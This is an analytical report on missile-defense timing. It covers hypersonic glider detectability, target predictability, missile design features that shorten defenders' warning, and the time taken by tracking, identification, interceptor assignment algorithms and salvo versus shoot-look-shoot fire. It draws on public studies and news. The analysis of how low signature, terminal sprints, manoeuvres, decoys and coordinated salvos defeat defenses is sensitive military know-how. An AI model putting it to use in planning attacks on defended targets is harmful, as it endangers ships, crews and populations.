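After these corrections, the glider's brightness at 6 km/s fell from 370 to 22.1 in the newer system's band and from 43 to 2.95 in the older system's. The older satellites would miss the glider, but the newer ones would still detect it with a margin of more than three.

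Tracy and Wright (2023), in a reply under the same title, accepted the new data on drag and nose angle as improvements. They pointed out that Niu and colleagues simulated the same shape in 2019 and found about 100 at 5.4 km/s, while Candler and Leyva found about 18. The difference in altitude between the two runs explains only some of that gap, and nobody has explained the rest. Both sides agree that the newer satellites can see a fast glider. Tracy and Wright concede that the lower estimates could matter near Mach 5, but add that an attacker could never be confident of going unseen.

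This leaves doubt about the shorter-range gliders, the kind a ship would face. Candler and Leyva found that brightness falls roughly linearly between 6 and 3 km/s, but they did not model lower speeds. If brightness fell in proportion to speed, the Case D glider at 2.4 km/s would emit about 9, or 1.5 times the newer system's threshold. A slightly steeper fall or a smaller vehicle would put it below the threshold. In Tracy and Wright's original model, such a glider stayed visible down to 1.6 km/s, but that model predicted a brighter skin than Candler and Leyva's.

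Designers can also try to reduce a glider's infrared glow. Feng, Long and Bai, in *Aerodynamic-infrared integrated stealth design method of hypersonic glide vehicles*, describe a program that reshapes an HTV-2 type of glider to lower its infrared brightness while keeping its aerodynamic performance. They report trade-offs involving the nose radius and how readily the surface material radiates. This is simulation work, but it suggests that engineers could reduce a margin of three over a satellite's detection threshold.

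Other researchers are looking for signals besides the heat of the weapon's surface. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*, the missile-defense analyst Dahlgren describes work on the wakes and plumes of hypersonic weapons, where gas torn from the surface may give off unusual wavelengths. Candler and Leyva cite a finding that the gas around a glider glows several orders of magnitude less than its surface in the infrared, so a sensor for wakes would probably have to use wavelengths outside the infrared. New tracking satellites may settle part of the question by detecting fainter signals.

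### Whether the target can be predicted

After a ballistic missile's motor stops, a defender can calculate roughly where it will land. Because a glider can turn, a particular city or ship may learn much later that it is the target, even though the time from detection to impact stays the same. Its useful warning starts then.

*Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator* (Tracy, Wright and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that maps the area a glider can still reach. In its first example, a glider like Russia's Avangard is launched from Kozelsk towards the missile silos at Minot, North Dakota, and starts its glide over north-eastern Canada at 6 km/s. At that point it could still reach essentially the whole continental United States. American officials could not tell whether the target was the silos, Washington or a conventional base,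 and would have to choose a response before impact without knowing.

The manual also states that the glider could fly another 9 minutes and cover about 7,000 km, which would require an average speed of 13 km/s. The glide equation gives about 9 minutes for the 3,000 km to Minot and almost half an hour for the full 7,000 km, so the manual probably pairs the flight time to Minot with the full distance. The mistake makes the glider seem much faster than it is in the model, but it doesn't affect the map.

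The second example is a shorter-range glider, such as China's DF-17, fired from Ganzhou towards the middle of the South China Sea. It would threaten a large part of that sea but probably neither Taiwan nor the Philippines, so governments in the region would know fairly early that the attack was aimed at ships. But many ships could be inside the threatened area, and each crew would have to assume the glider was aimed at them until it turned away.

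A glider that banks uses part of its lift to change direction, sinks into denser air and loses speed and range, so the area it can reach shrinks throughout the flight. But Tracy and Wright calculated that even a glider too slow for the newer satellites to detect could still turn up to 200 km to the side and fly up to 400 km forward, over an area about the size of Pennsylvania. A ballistic missile with a manoeuvring warhead can also shift its aim by hundreds of kilometres as it re-enters, so at short range gliders are not the only weapons whose targets are hard to predict. The claim that gliders are unpredictable is strongest at intercontinental range, where no ballistic warhead can match an Avangard's reach.

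### Missiles used in Ukraine and by Iran

The "hypersonic" missiles best known from recent wars fly mostly as ballistic missiles do. Russia announced its first strike on Ukraine with the Kinzhal in March 2022. Wright and Tracy class it as an air-launched ballistic missile that steers with fins during re-entry, with a reported speed of Mach 10 and a range of up to about 1,500 km. In May 2023 Ukraine said a Patriot battery had shot one down over Kyiv, and the Pentagon confirmed it. A Patriot crew can therefore detect a Kinzhal in time to fire at it, at least when the missile is heading for the area the battery defends. Neither government published the timings. Ukrainian authorities also sound the alarm when a MiG-31 that can carry the missile takes off, though many of these alarms have ended without a launch.

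A missile's top speed is a poor guide to warning time, as Russia's Oreshnik strike on Dnipro in November 2024 shows. Ukraine's military intelligence put the missile's final speed above Mach 11 and its flight time at 15 minutes. The launch site was about 800 km away, and a minimum-energy flight over that distance takes about 7 minutes. If these figures are right, the missile flew a very high arc, and Ukraine had about twice as much time as a minimum-energy flight would have allowed, provided that someone saw the launch and passed the warning on.

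Iran said it fired its Fattah missile at Israel in October 2024 and again in June 2025, and calls it hypersonic. Outside analysts generally describe the first version as a ballistic missile with a manoeuvring warhead. Flight time depends on speed and distance, regardless of the label. Tracy and colleagues give a speed of 3.6 km/s for the Emad, an older Iranian medium-range missile. Their formula linking speed and range gives a range of about 1,700 km at that speed, and a minimum-energy flight of that length takes between 10 and 11 minutes.

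## Missile designs that shorten the defender's time

In the budget from the first section, H = (D − K)/v − K/u − M, a missile's design can shorten the defender's time through every variable except u, the interceptor's speed. A missile that is harder to see reduces D, the distance at first detection, and a faster one raises v. Speed can also increase the keep-out range, K, because debris from a fast missile carries farther. Turns, decoys and simultaneous arrivals lengthen M, the machine time.

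| Design choice | Effect on the defender | Term | Fielded example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight and small radar signature | Later detection | D | Naval Strike Missile (Norway) |
| High speed or a final supersonic sprint | Shorter window, wider debris | v, K | YJ-18 (China) |
| Weaving and late turns | Longer tracking, more interceptors used | M | KN-23 (North Korea) |
| Arrival together from several directions | Longer weapon assignment | M | Naval Strike Missile, fired in salvo |
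| Ambiguous trajectories and decoys | Longer classification | M | Iskander-M (Russia) |

### Low flight and a small signature

The Norwegian company Kongsberg has built the Naval Strike Missile for Norway's navy since 2007. The US Navy chose it in 2018 for its Littoral Combat Ships (Parsch 2024, *Kongsberg RGM-184 NSM*). The missile skims the sea and has a small radar cross-section. According to The War Zone's *This Image Of A Naval Strike Missile Launch Shows A Key Tenet*, its shape weakens the radar echo most from head-on, which is the target ship's view of it. It finds the ship with an infrared camera and emits no radar signal, so a receiver that detects missile radars, one of the sensors Ousborne wanted on ships, would not detect it.

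If clutter and a weak echo delay the first detection of a subsonic sea-skimmer from the horizon, at 27.6 km, to 15 km, the reference ship's warning time falls from 96 s to 52 s. A missile detected at the horizon would have to fly 84% faster to leave the ship the same 52 s.

The National Research Council's 2001 committee noted that a missile's radar cross-section varies with the viewing angle and the radar's frequency, so another ship some distance away may detect a missile that the ship under attack cannot. This helps only if the two ships can share the track in time.

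### Speed and the final sprint

China's YJ-18 anti-ship missile cruises at about Mach 0.8 for most of its flight, according to Pilger (2015) in *China's New YJ-18 Antiship Cruise Missile*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission. Citing media reports, he writes that the warhead accelerates to as much as Mach 3 about 20 nautical miles (37 km) from the target. Those reports are weak evidence, and Pilger inferred some of the missile's features from similar weapons.

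If they are right, the sprint starts about 9 km beyond the reference ship's horizon, so the ship's own radar never detects the slow part of the flight. The warning time is about 27 s, as in Case B, provided the missile has reached full speed when it comes into view. At cruising speed, the warning time would have been about 100 s.

An aircraft could detect the missile earlier, but the sprint would make that early track less useful, because an intercept point calculated for a target at Mach 0.8 is badly wrong once the target has almost quadrupled its speed. In 2008 RANE Worldview warned that missiles of this kind might require changes to ships' tracking software, and that the US Navy's Coyote target did not fully reproduce a subsonic approach followed by a supersonic sprint. It also quoted Admiral Timothy Keating, then head of US Pacific Command, telling Congress that his forces were less capable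 than he would like of defending against Russia's Sizzler, which has a similar profile.

Speed also affects K. If a commander facing the Case B missile wants to intercept it at 3 km instead of 2 km because of the debris, the decision must come about 2.2 s earlier. That loss is small when a subsonic missile leaves a minute to spare, but noticeable when the whole warning is 27 s.

### The 1998 calculation: signature against speed

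In 1998, a National Research Council committee used a simple model to compare the effects of missile speed and signature. It was checking a claim it had heard, that a Mach 8 missile would be significantly less vulnerable to ground-based air defenses than a Mach 6.5 one. The hypothetical defender had a radar with a range of 160 nautical miles (296 km), a reaction time of 8 s and an interceptor that averaged Mach 5. Three missiles of the same size and shape flew level towards it, one at a time.

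The interceptor's range against a missile with a cross-section of one square metre was about 55 nautical miles (102 km) or more at all three speeds. Its range was far shorter when the missile's cross-section was 0.01 square metres.

| Missile speed | Height | Intercept range at 0.01 m² | Time to spare at 0.01 m² | Time to spare at 1 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 4 | 85,000 ft (26 km) | 22 nmi (41 km) | about 50 s | about 220 s |
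| Mach 6.5 | 107,000 ft (33 km) | 12 nmi (22 km) | about 15 s | about 120 s |
| Mach 8 | 115,000 ft (35 km) | 6 nmi (11 km) | about 5 s | about 90 s |

The intercept ranges come from the committee. The last two columns are calculated here from its inputs and show how much delay a human decision could add to the 8 s reaction before the intercept would occur directly above the battery. The committee thought the radar was unlikely to follow a missile beyond that point.

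A smaller radar signature has such a strong effect because it delays detection, the first step in the engagement. Reducing the radar cross-section a hundredfold cuts detection range from 160 to 51 nautical miles, and a Mach 8 missile covers the difference in about 85 s. Nearly all of that time would otherwise have been available for a human decision.

A missile flying at Mach 8 instead of Mach 6.5 gives the defender about 30 s less if it has the larger radar signature and 10 s less if it has the smaller one. This comparison understates the importance of speed a little, because the signature changes a hundredfold and the speed by only 23%. But the committee also found that a moderate reduction in signature would offset the slower missile's disadvantage. It concluded that radar cross-section was the most important factor in a hypersonic missile's survival.

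That conclusion holds for the speeds the committee was asked about, but does not necessarily extend to all missiles. Speed matters a great deal between Mach 4 and Mach 6.5, where the time to spare at the smaller signature drops from 50 s to 15 s. The committee also gave all three missiles the same size, although it thought a slower one might be smaller and harder to see. In a separate estimate of whether the interceptor's warhead would pass close enough to destroy the target, the defense became markedly less lethal for signatures below a tenth of a square metre.

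The defender in the model is also out of date. The committee expected that by about 2015 a hypersonic missile could face larger radars and faster, more agile interceptors designed to stop ballistic missiles. Besides the Kinzhal that a Patriot stopped over Kyiv, Ukraine claims to have shot down some of Russia's Zircon hypersonic cruise missiles with the same system, according to Military Times' *DARPA developing hypersonic cruise missile to evade enemy air defenses* (2026). Although these claims come from one side in a war, they make it hard to treat 6 nautical miles as a current figure, but the 1998 relationship between signature, speed and time still holds.

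### Turns that spoil the prediction

A missile that turns late moves away from the point the interceptor is flying to. The 2001 committee estimated that cruise missiles then in service could turn at up to 6 to 8 g. At 8 g, a missile moves nearly 90 m off its predicted path in 1.5 s. The 1998 committee assumed that response time for its interceptor, whose warhead was lethal within about 30 m. The interceptor can correct its course only if it has fresh tracking data and can turn sharply enough. The 2001 committee therefore expected defenders to need faster data rates and major changes to their tracking software. It projected turns of 10 to more than 20 g by 2020, although some members doubted that missiles would exceed 20 g.

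The KN-23, a short-range ballistic missile that North Korea supplies to Russia, can reportedly pull up during its final descent. In May 2025 Yurii Ihnat, the spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that the KN-23 and Russia's Iskander-M manoeuvre in flight. This makes it harder for the Patriot's software to predict where they will be, he said, though interception remains possible.

The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports results that a US inspector general published in August 2025, based partly on information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June 2025, and shot down or suppressed seven of 13 on 9 July. The inspector general's report attributes the results to Russian improvements, including manoeuvres. It doesn't name the missile types or describe the improvements,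 and a shortage of interceptors could also explain a low number of interceptions. Two attacks with such different results are weak evidence of how much the improvements reduced interceptions.

Manoeuvring also makes defenders use more interceptors. Kaushal (2025), in *The Operational and Strategic Ramifications of Hypersonic Weapons*, argues that when defenders cannot track a missile well through the long middle part of its flight, they must stop it near the end, when they have no time to fire, check the result and fire again, so they have to fire salvos. He cites an estimate that stopping short-range ballistic missiles can use up every interceptor in a battery. The crew then has less to decide about each missile, but a wrong decision does more harm because it can leave them without interceptors for the next attack.

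### Many missiles, and objects that are hard to classify

Kongsberg's *NSM CDS* (2023), a leaflet on the coastal version of the Naval Strike Missile, lists "coordinated time on target(s) for salvo firings" among the missile's features. If four subsonic sea-skimmers arrive 10 s apart, the last reaches the keep-out range 30 s after the first, and the crew can use those 30 s. If they arrive together, a person who takes 10 s over each missile would need 40 s before a single shared deadline, and the computer has to divide interceptors and radar beams among the four before it can recommend anything.

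Pilger calls attacks by several missiles from different directions a formidable challenge for ships' defenses. Kaushal adds that an attacker can combine ballistic and hypersonic missiles, which arrive at different heights as well as from different sides.

Decoys make classification take longer. The Iskander-M, which Russia has used heavily in Ukraine, can carry decoys that became publicly known only in 2022, according to The War Zone. Later finds suggest that not every missile has them. Ihnat said that the modified missiles also had radar decoys.

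Above the atmosphere, a light decoy falls at the same speed as a warhead, so a defender who cannot tell them apart may have to wait for re-entry, when air slows the decoy more. The 2001 committee put the flight time after re-entry at 10 to 40 s for ballistic missiles with ranges up to 3,500 km. In Case C, the anti-ship ballistic missile from 300 km away, waiting for re-entry could shrink the defender's window from about four minutes to roughly half a minute, even though the radar detects the missile almost from launch.

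The effectiveness of such countermeasures has long been disputed. The 2001 committee listed decoys, chaff, jammers and cooled shrouds among the likely responses to missile defenses, but said that many of them had proved difficult for American engineers to build into their own missiles. It warned against simple physics arguments that defenses must fail, and referred to classified work on defeating countermeasures, which outsiders can't check.

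An unusual flight path can also slow classification, even without decoys. Kaushal writes that weapons flying at around 40 km fall between air defense, which handles aircraft and cruise missiles, and ballistic missile defense. Allies can lose critical seconds when they classify such a target differently, he says, though he gives no figure. This delay comes more from organisation than from physics, so agreeing on the categories beforehand should remove much of it.

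### What the attacker gives up

The clearest drawback of speed is shorter range. The 2001 committee explained that a cruise missile gets less lift for each unit of drag as it flies faster, and so covers less distance. The YJ-18 avoids most of this loss by flying slowly until the last few miles. Pilger gives it a range of 290 nautical miles (537 km), though some of his sources give a figure nearer 120. In the same comparison, the Moskit, which is supersonic at low altitude, has a range of 65 nautical miles, but the two missiles also differ in age and design. Flying low shortens range too, since jet engines burn less fuel in the thin air higher up.

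A slow cruise gives the target more time to move. At Mach 0.8 the YJ-18 would need about 32 minutes to cover 290 nautical miles, and in that time a ship at 30 knots can move 16 nautical miles (29 km). The attacker has to predict where the ship will be or update the missile in flight. In 2015 the Pentagon considered it unclear whether China could collect accurate targeting data and pass it on in time beyond the island chain nearest its coast.

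Flying fast and low also makes the last part of the missile's search harder, because it leaves the missile less time. The horizon prevents a missile at 5 m that relies on its own seeker from looking for the reference ship beyond 27.6 km. At Mach 3, the missile then has the same 27 s as the ship, during which it must find the ship and ignore decoys and jamming. Crews with no useful shot left can still try to mislead the seeker.

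Kaushal writes that a hypersonic cruise missile has to fly at around 20 km for its scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic airstream, to work. At that height, the missile is above the reference ship's horizon from more than 500 km away, which adds to the doubts about the US Navy's figure of 10 s. Ballistic missiles on lower, quicker paths meet more air, which heats them for longer and tends to make them less accurate.

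Turns and decoys reduce a missile's payload or speed. A weaving glider slows down, which gives the defender some time back. A warhead that dodges needs terminal guidance to hit a precise target, and the 2001 committee noted that this equipment takes weight and volume away from the warhead.

Cost limits how many such weapons an attacker can fire. Kaushal cites about $40 million for a current hypersonic missile, a price he thinks is too high for most battlefield targets. But *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) reports a budget request for 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles through fiscal 2031 at $10.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. If the Pentagon gets close to that price, large salvos of fast missiles become more plausible.

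The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative projects, sought the same combination in August 2026, when it requested ideas for a Next Generation Hypersonic Cruise Missile. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA looking to develop ‘foundation’ of next-generation hypersonic missile work* (2026), DARPA complained that existing designs offer "predictable, incremental gains in isolated performance metrics" and cost too much to build in large numbers. It wants a large increase in range, cruising speed or altitude, and asks companies how they would balance these against manoeuvrability and signature. It sets no required speed, according to Military Times, and lists high-temperature materials and heat management among the technologies it needs.

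Those trade-offs are close to the ones the 1998 committee examined, and focusing on speed alone would have ignored its main finding. DARPA's *Industry Day* (2026), the notice for a 22 September briefing, describes a demonstrator that companies would design, build and fly, with a formal call for proposals still to come. Of the improvements DARPA seeks, higher cruising speed would shorten the defender's window directly, while greater altitude would bring the missile above the radar horizon sooner. Affordable mass production may matter as much as either, because a crew would have to deal with more missiles at once.

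## How long detection, classification and weapon assignment take

Every reference case allows 8 s of machine time between first detection and launch. Some steps take microseconds and others take seconds, so a faster computer shortens only part of the total.

### What the 8 s includes

In the National Research Council committee's 8 s, its hypothetical battery established a firm track, identified the target and launched. Ousborne calls this interval, from detection to missile launch, "reaction time". The committee didn't divide the 8 s among the three steps or state whether it included an operator's approval. If approval was included, the reference budget counts some human time as machine time, and people have more time than the budget shows.

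One textbook exercise in air defense assumes 10 s instead. Both figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements of a real system. The table shows how a 10 s delay affects the reference ship if the ship first detects a missile at its radar horizon, 27.6 km away.

| Missile speed | Distance flown in 10 s | Share of the 27.6 km | Farthest intercept with no delay | Farthest intercept after 10 s |
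|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 1 (0.34 km/s) | 3.4 km | 12% | 19.7 km | 17.3 km |
| Mach 3 (1.02 km/s) | 10.2 km | 37% | 12.5 km | 7.9 km |

Assuming 10 s instead of 8 s leaves 2 s less for a human decision in every case. This matters little against the subsonic missile in Case A but more in Case B, where the total warning time is only 27 s.

### Confirming the track

A radar that turns once every 4 s can use up all the available time before it confirms a track. Ousborne described upgrades to two US Navy radars that would cut the time to form a track "from several seconds to less than one second". After a first detection, the upgraded radar points another beam, slightly offset in direction, at the same spot before the antenna has moved on, so it can confirm the object in a single turn. These were design goals in 1993, not test results.

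Once the radar in the National Research Council model is following a target continuously, it takes ten measurements a second. Three measurements therefore span 0.2 s, and the radar could make 80 during the 8 s reaction time.

The track also has to be accurate enough to show where the missile is going. Ousborne wanted infrared and radio sensors that measure direction to about a milliradian, which is 20 m sideways at 20 km. Suppose a computer takes two such measurements of a missile 20 km away, draws a line through them and extends it to the ship. For a missile at Mach 0.85, the line is typically off by about 1.9 km at the ship if the measurements are 1 s apart, and by about 0.5 km if they are 4 s apart. For a missile at Mach 3, the errors are about 0.5 km and 0.1 km, because it flies farther between measurements.

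Until the error in its estimated course is small enough, a missile that will hit the ship looks the same as one that will pass a kilometre away. If the measurement errors were independent, taking ten measurements a second instead of only the first and last would cut the course error after 1 s by about a third, while a faster processor would not reduce it.

### Identifying the object

Neither the committee nor Ousborne gives a separate time for identification. The time depends on what evidence the sensors can collect. A friendly aircraft's transponder answers an electronic challenge almost at once, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that an object is hostile. Ousborne proposed a radar receiver that would recognise types of target from the modulation of their echoes. He also wanted a receiver that would measure the frequency, pulse pattern and scan rate of the missile's own radar. That works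 only if the missile is transmitting.

Speed and height are often the quickest evidence of what an object is. They are nearly enough to identify a Mach 3 sea-skimming missile but not a slow object near a coast, so identification tends to take longest when the missile is slow and the defender has the most time. Ballistic missiles with decoys are an exception, because the defender has to wait for re-entry to tell the warhead from the decoys.

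### Scoring a track

To rank the tracks, the computer usually starts with the closest approach and the time left before it. If r is the missile's position relative to the ship and V is its velocity, both written as vectors, a missile that keeps its course comes closest after

t = −(r · V) / |V|²

and its distance from the ship at that moment is |r + V t|.

For example, a track 20 km east and 1 km north of the ship, flying due west at 0.29 km/s, comes closest after 69 s, at a distance of 1 km. A second ship 1 km north of the first lies directly in its path, so the computer has to repeat the calculation for every asset it defends.

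How much a small miss distance and a short time should count then depends on the target's identity. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) describes giving each target a value based on its type and probable point of impact. A US Navy officer's thesis, *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time* (Laird, 2016), scores each pairing of a weapon with a threat based on the threat's priority, the time available to engage it and the weapon's chance of destroying it. Laird's program first discards pairings that can't work, such as those where the threat is out of the weapon's range.

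Calculating the geometry takes a few dozen arithmetic operations for each pair of track and asset, so a modern processor could score a thousand tracks in well under a millisecond. People take far longer to settle the priorities, but they do this before the attack.

### Choosing interceptors

The standard weapon-target assignment problem is to minimise the total value of the targets expected to survive:

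Σ over targets j of w_j × Π over interceptors i sent at j of (1 − p_ij)

Here w_j is the value of target j and p_ij is the probability that interceptor i destroys it. Each interceptor can go to only one target. The product is the chance that the target survives every interceptor sent at it, assuming each one succeeds or fails independently. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of the interceptors to the sum, so that the computer doesn't use an expensive one for a tiny gain.

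Suppose a ship has three identical interceptors and faces two missiles. Each interceptor has a 0.6 chance of stopping the supersonic missile, which has a value of 10, and a 0.8 chance of stopping the subsonic one, which has a value of 6.

| Sent at supersonic missile | Sent at subsonic missile | Expected surviving value | Chance of stopping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.64 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.80 | 67% |
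| 1 | 2 | 4.24 | 58% |
| 0 | 3 | 10.05 | 0% |

A computer can find the best row without checking all four. It assigns each interceptor in turn to the missile where it removes the most value. The first goes to the supersonic missile, where it removes 6, against 4.8 for the subsonic one. The second goes to the subsonic missile. The third goes to the supersonic missile, where it removes another 2.4, against 0.96 for the subsonic one. Engineers call this the maximum marginal return method. Hosein and Athans prove that it always finds the best answer when the chance of a kill depends only on the target. Under that condition, each extra interceptor sent at a target removes less value than the one before, so the method never needs to revise an earlier choice.

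The proof no longer applies when the interceptors differ. Suppose the ship faces the same two missiles with these three:

| Interceptor | Chance against supersonic missile | Chance against subsonic missile |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The step-by-step method sends A at the supersonic missile because that reduces the expected surviving value most in one step. B follows it, and C goes to the subsonic missile, against which it is nearly useless. The expected surviving value is then 6.0, and the chance of stopping both missiles is only 18%. Saving A for the subsonic missile and sending B and C at the supersonic one lowers the expected surviving value to 3.2 and raises the chance of stopping both to 64%. A program that tried swapping pairs of interceptors would find this assignment with one swap, of A and C.

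### Why the exact problem grows hard

A ship that fires three interceptors at two targets can assign them in only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. With 20 different interceptors and 10 targets, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. If the 20 interceptors were identical, there would be only about 10 million ways to divide them among the targets, and the step-by-step method would find the best one without checking them all.

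Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general weapon assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most mathematicians doubt that such a method exists. Hosein and Athans wrote that the time any optimal algorithm needs will grow exponentially, but nobody has proved this. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular raid may be easy to solve.

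The problem is harder still when several missiles aim at each of several assets, because an asset survives only if the defense stops every missile that would have destroyed it. In one example from Hosein and Athans, ten missiles attack a single asset. Each missile would destroy it with probability 0.9, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of stopping its missile. The asset has about a 14% chance of surviving with one interceptor per missile and 69% with two. The second ten interceptors add far more than the first ten, so a method that looks only one interceptor ahead can give up on an asset too early. The best plan may also leave some assets undefended so that others survive. Hosein and Athans replace the true curve of survival chance against interceptors with a smoother one, on which looking one interceptor ahead works, and they show that the resulting plan is close to the best possible.

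A nearly optimal assignment is usually good enough because the inputs are uncertain. In the example with identical interceptors, if the chance of stopping the supersonic missile is really 0.5 instead of 0.6, the best assignment stays the same but the expected surviving value rises from 2.8 to 3.7. That change is larger than the few percent a good approximate method typically loses.

### Published solve times

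For 100 targets and 200 interceptors, the maximum marginal return method needs on the order of 1,500 basic steps, which takes microseconds. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes another fast method, the Hungarian method, for the case where each interceptor takes one target and the numbers are equal. It solves that case exactly, in a time that grows with the cube of the number of targets, so 100 targets require on the order of a million steps.

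About twenty years ago, researchers could solve the general problem exactly for 80 weapons and 80 targets, and get almost optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions in seconds for problems that previously took hours. Its method builds up a short list of promising assignments instead of listing them all, and handles up to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. This result undermines the general claim, which Mammadov and colleagues still make, that exact methods are impractical for large real problems. However, the standard problem leaves out much that a real ship must consider, such as radar beams and changing ranges.

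Laird's program includes more of those details. It plans over three time periods, so it can reserve a weapon for a threat that is not yet within range. On an ordinary laptop it took about 2 s for four threats and two launchers. For 13 threats and four weapon systems, with 312 possible pairings, the thesis gives 2 s in one place and 3 s in another, which is 7 to 11% of the warning time in Case B. Laird wrote the program partly in a spreadsheet's macro language, so faster code could probably shorten the run. According to the thesis, the Navy was pairing weapons with swarming threats by hand at the time.

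Some newer methods are not obviously faster. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) states that weapon assignment typically needs a solution within a few seconds. Its method, which repeatedly improves a set of candidate answers on a graphics processor, averaged about 10 s on general mathematical test problems. The rival methods took from 21 s to more than 400 s.

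Learning-based methods do most of their computing in advance, when engineers train a neural network on many example problems. The trained network then proposes an answer quickly. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports that its network outperforms selected exact and approximate algorithms. A similar problem, assigning robots to teams, gives a rough idea of the speed. In *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026), with 18 robots in six teams, an exhaustive search took 35.4 s over three decisions, while the learned method took 0.228 s over five decisions. With 21 robots in seven teams, the search hit its one-hour limit during the first decision, while the learned method needed 0.292 s.

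The network took under a millisecond of the decision time. Preparing its inputs and checking which moves were allowed took the rest, more than 99%. These figures are for robot teams, but a missile defense system also has to prepare its inputs before any algorithm can start.

Other research studies what the computer should optimize. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) considers goals such as maximizing the chance of clearing every threat before a deadline. It proves limits on how far certain rules can fall short of the best possible result. These rules are simple enough to run in real time.

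### Data links and launch preparation

Even a ship that needs no outside data link to detect, track and fire has to move data between its radar, computers and launcher before launch. In 1993 Ousborne wrote that central processors and fixed point-to-point connections limited how far many of the Navy's existing systems could grow. He expected a design with many small processors on shared networks to react in half the time of the most advanced systems then in service. If he was right, computing and internal communication took up a large part of reaction time in the early 1990s.

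Links between ships can add much more delay. Radio waves cross 100 km in a third of a millisecond, so the wait is mainly for a turn to transmit. On Link 16, the data link that NATO forces share, terminals take turns in a cycle that repeats every 12 s. If a ship sends a track once per cycle, a Mach 3 missile flies about 12 km between reports.

Ships that divide the assignment among themselves also need to communicate. In the method Mammadov and colleagues propose, each ship or vehicle bids for targets using only information about its own weapons, and the group then settles conflicting bids over several rounds of messages. The design keeps messages to a minimum, mainly because radio transmissions can reveal the sender's position. It also avoids sending everything to one central computer, which would take time and create a single point of failure.

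Ousborne lists a fast warm-up and a short interval between launches among the requirements for a ship's interceptors, but gives no times for either. The National Research Council model's only bound on launch preparation is the 8 s total.

### Which stage takes longest

| Stage | Figure or bound | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Track confirmation | 8 s with a slow rotating radar; under 1 s with an upgraded one | Calculation from a 4 s rotation; design goal in Ousborne |
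| Identification | No separate figure in either source of reaction times | Part of the 8 s in the National Research Council model |
| Threat evaluation | Well under 1 ms | Calculation for 1,000 tracks |
| Weapon assignment | Microseconds for the step-by-step method; 2 to 3 s for a detailed plan | Calculation; Laird |
| Data links | None from outside for a ship acting alone; up to 12 s between reports on a shared link | One report per Link 16 cycle |
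| Launch preparation | Less than 8 s | Part of the same 8 s |

In the table, only threat evaluation and weapon assignment are nearly instant, although people who want a human in the decision are sometimes told that computers have made the rest of the engagement nearly instant too. Against a single missile, these two steps take a negligible share of the 8 s. Against a mixed raid, a slow optimiser can still take 2 to 3 s, which is longer than a fast radar needs to form a track, but a crew can use a simpler method and refine the plan during the engagement.

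On a ship with a slowly rotating radar, track confirmation takes the longest, since it can use the whole 8 s allowance. A radar that forms a track in under a second leaves about 7 s for identification, launch preparation and perhaps an operator's approval. Identification probably takes the largest share of those 7 s when the object is slow or ambiguous, but this is an inference from the remaining time, because the committee never measured the steps separately. Against a Mach 3 sea-skimmer, identification may be very quick, and launch preparation could take longer.

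How to shorten machine time therefore depends on the ship. Replacing a rotating radar could save several seconds against any missile. Setting rules beforehand for what counts as hostile could save time on identification, but it also raises the risk of firing at the wrong object. A faster assignment program would save almost nothing against one missile, and at most 2 or 3 s in a raid like Laird's.

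## How many shots fit in the window

The time left after the machines do their part can go to a person's decision or to firing more interceptors. If the crew decides early, it can fire, see a miss and fire again, but if it decides late, it may get only one launch and then has to choose how many interceptors to put into it.

### Shoot-look-shoot and salvo fire

Suppose each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, known as its single-shot kill probability. A salvo of two lets the missile through only if both miss, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Shoot-look-shoot with two interceptors also lets 9% through, but it fires the second only if the first misses, in 30% of cases, so it uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of 2. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, make the same comparison for a kill probability of 0.9. Both methods then stop 99% of targets,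 but shoot-look-shoot uses an average of 1.1 interceptors instead of 2.

Using fewer interceptors matters because a ship carries a fixed number of them. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Surface-to-Air-Missiles for Guided Missile Destroyer Loadout*, a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, Campbell (2025) considers a destroyer with 96 launch cells and gives half of them to self-defense interceptors. At a kill probability of 0.7, those 48 interceptors would last for 24 incoming missiles if the crew fired pairs, and for about 37 if it fired one at a time and used a second only when the first missed.

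Looking between shots also lets a crew send its remaining interceptors where they are needed. If a ship with four interceptors faces two missiles and fires two at each, it stops both 83% of the time. If it fires one at each, looks, and uses the other two on whatever survives, it stops both 92% of the time. Glazebrook and Washburn found the same pattern in larger problems. The best plan holds some interceptors back while there are more chances to fire, then fires all that remain at the last chance.

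But if the look is wrong 10% of the time, the crew sometimes ignores a missile that is still flying, and the share of missiles that get through rises from 9% to 11%.

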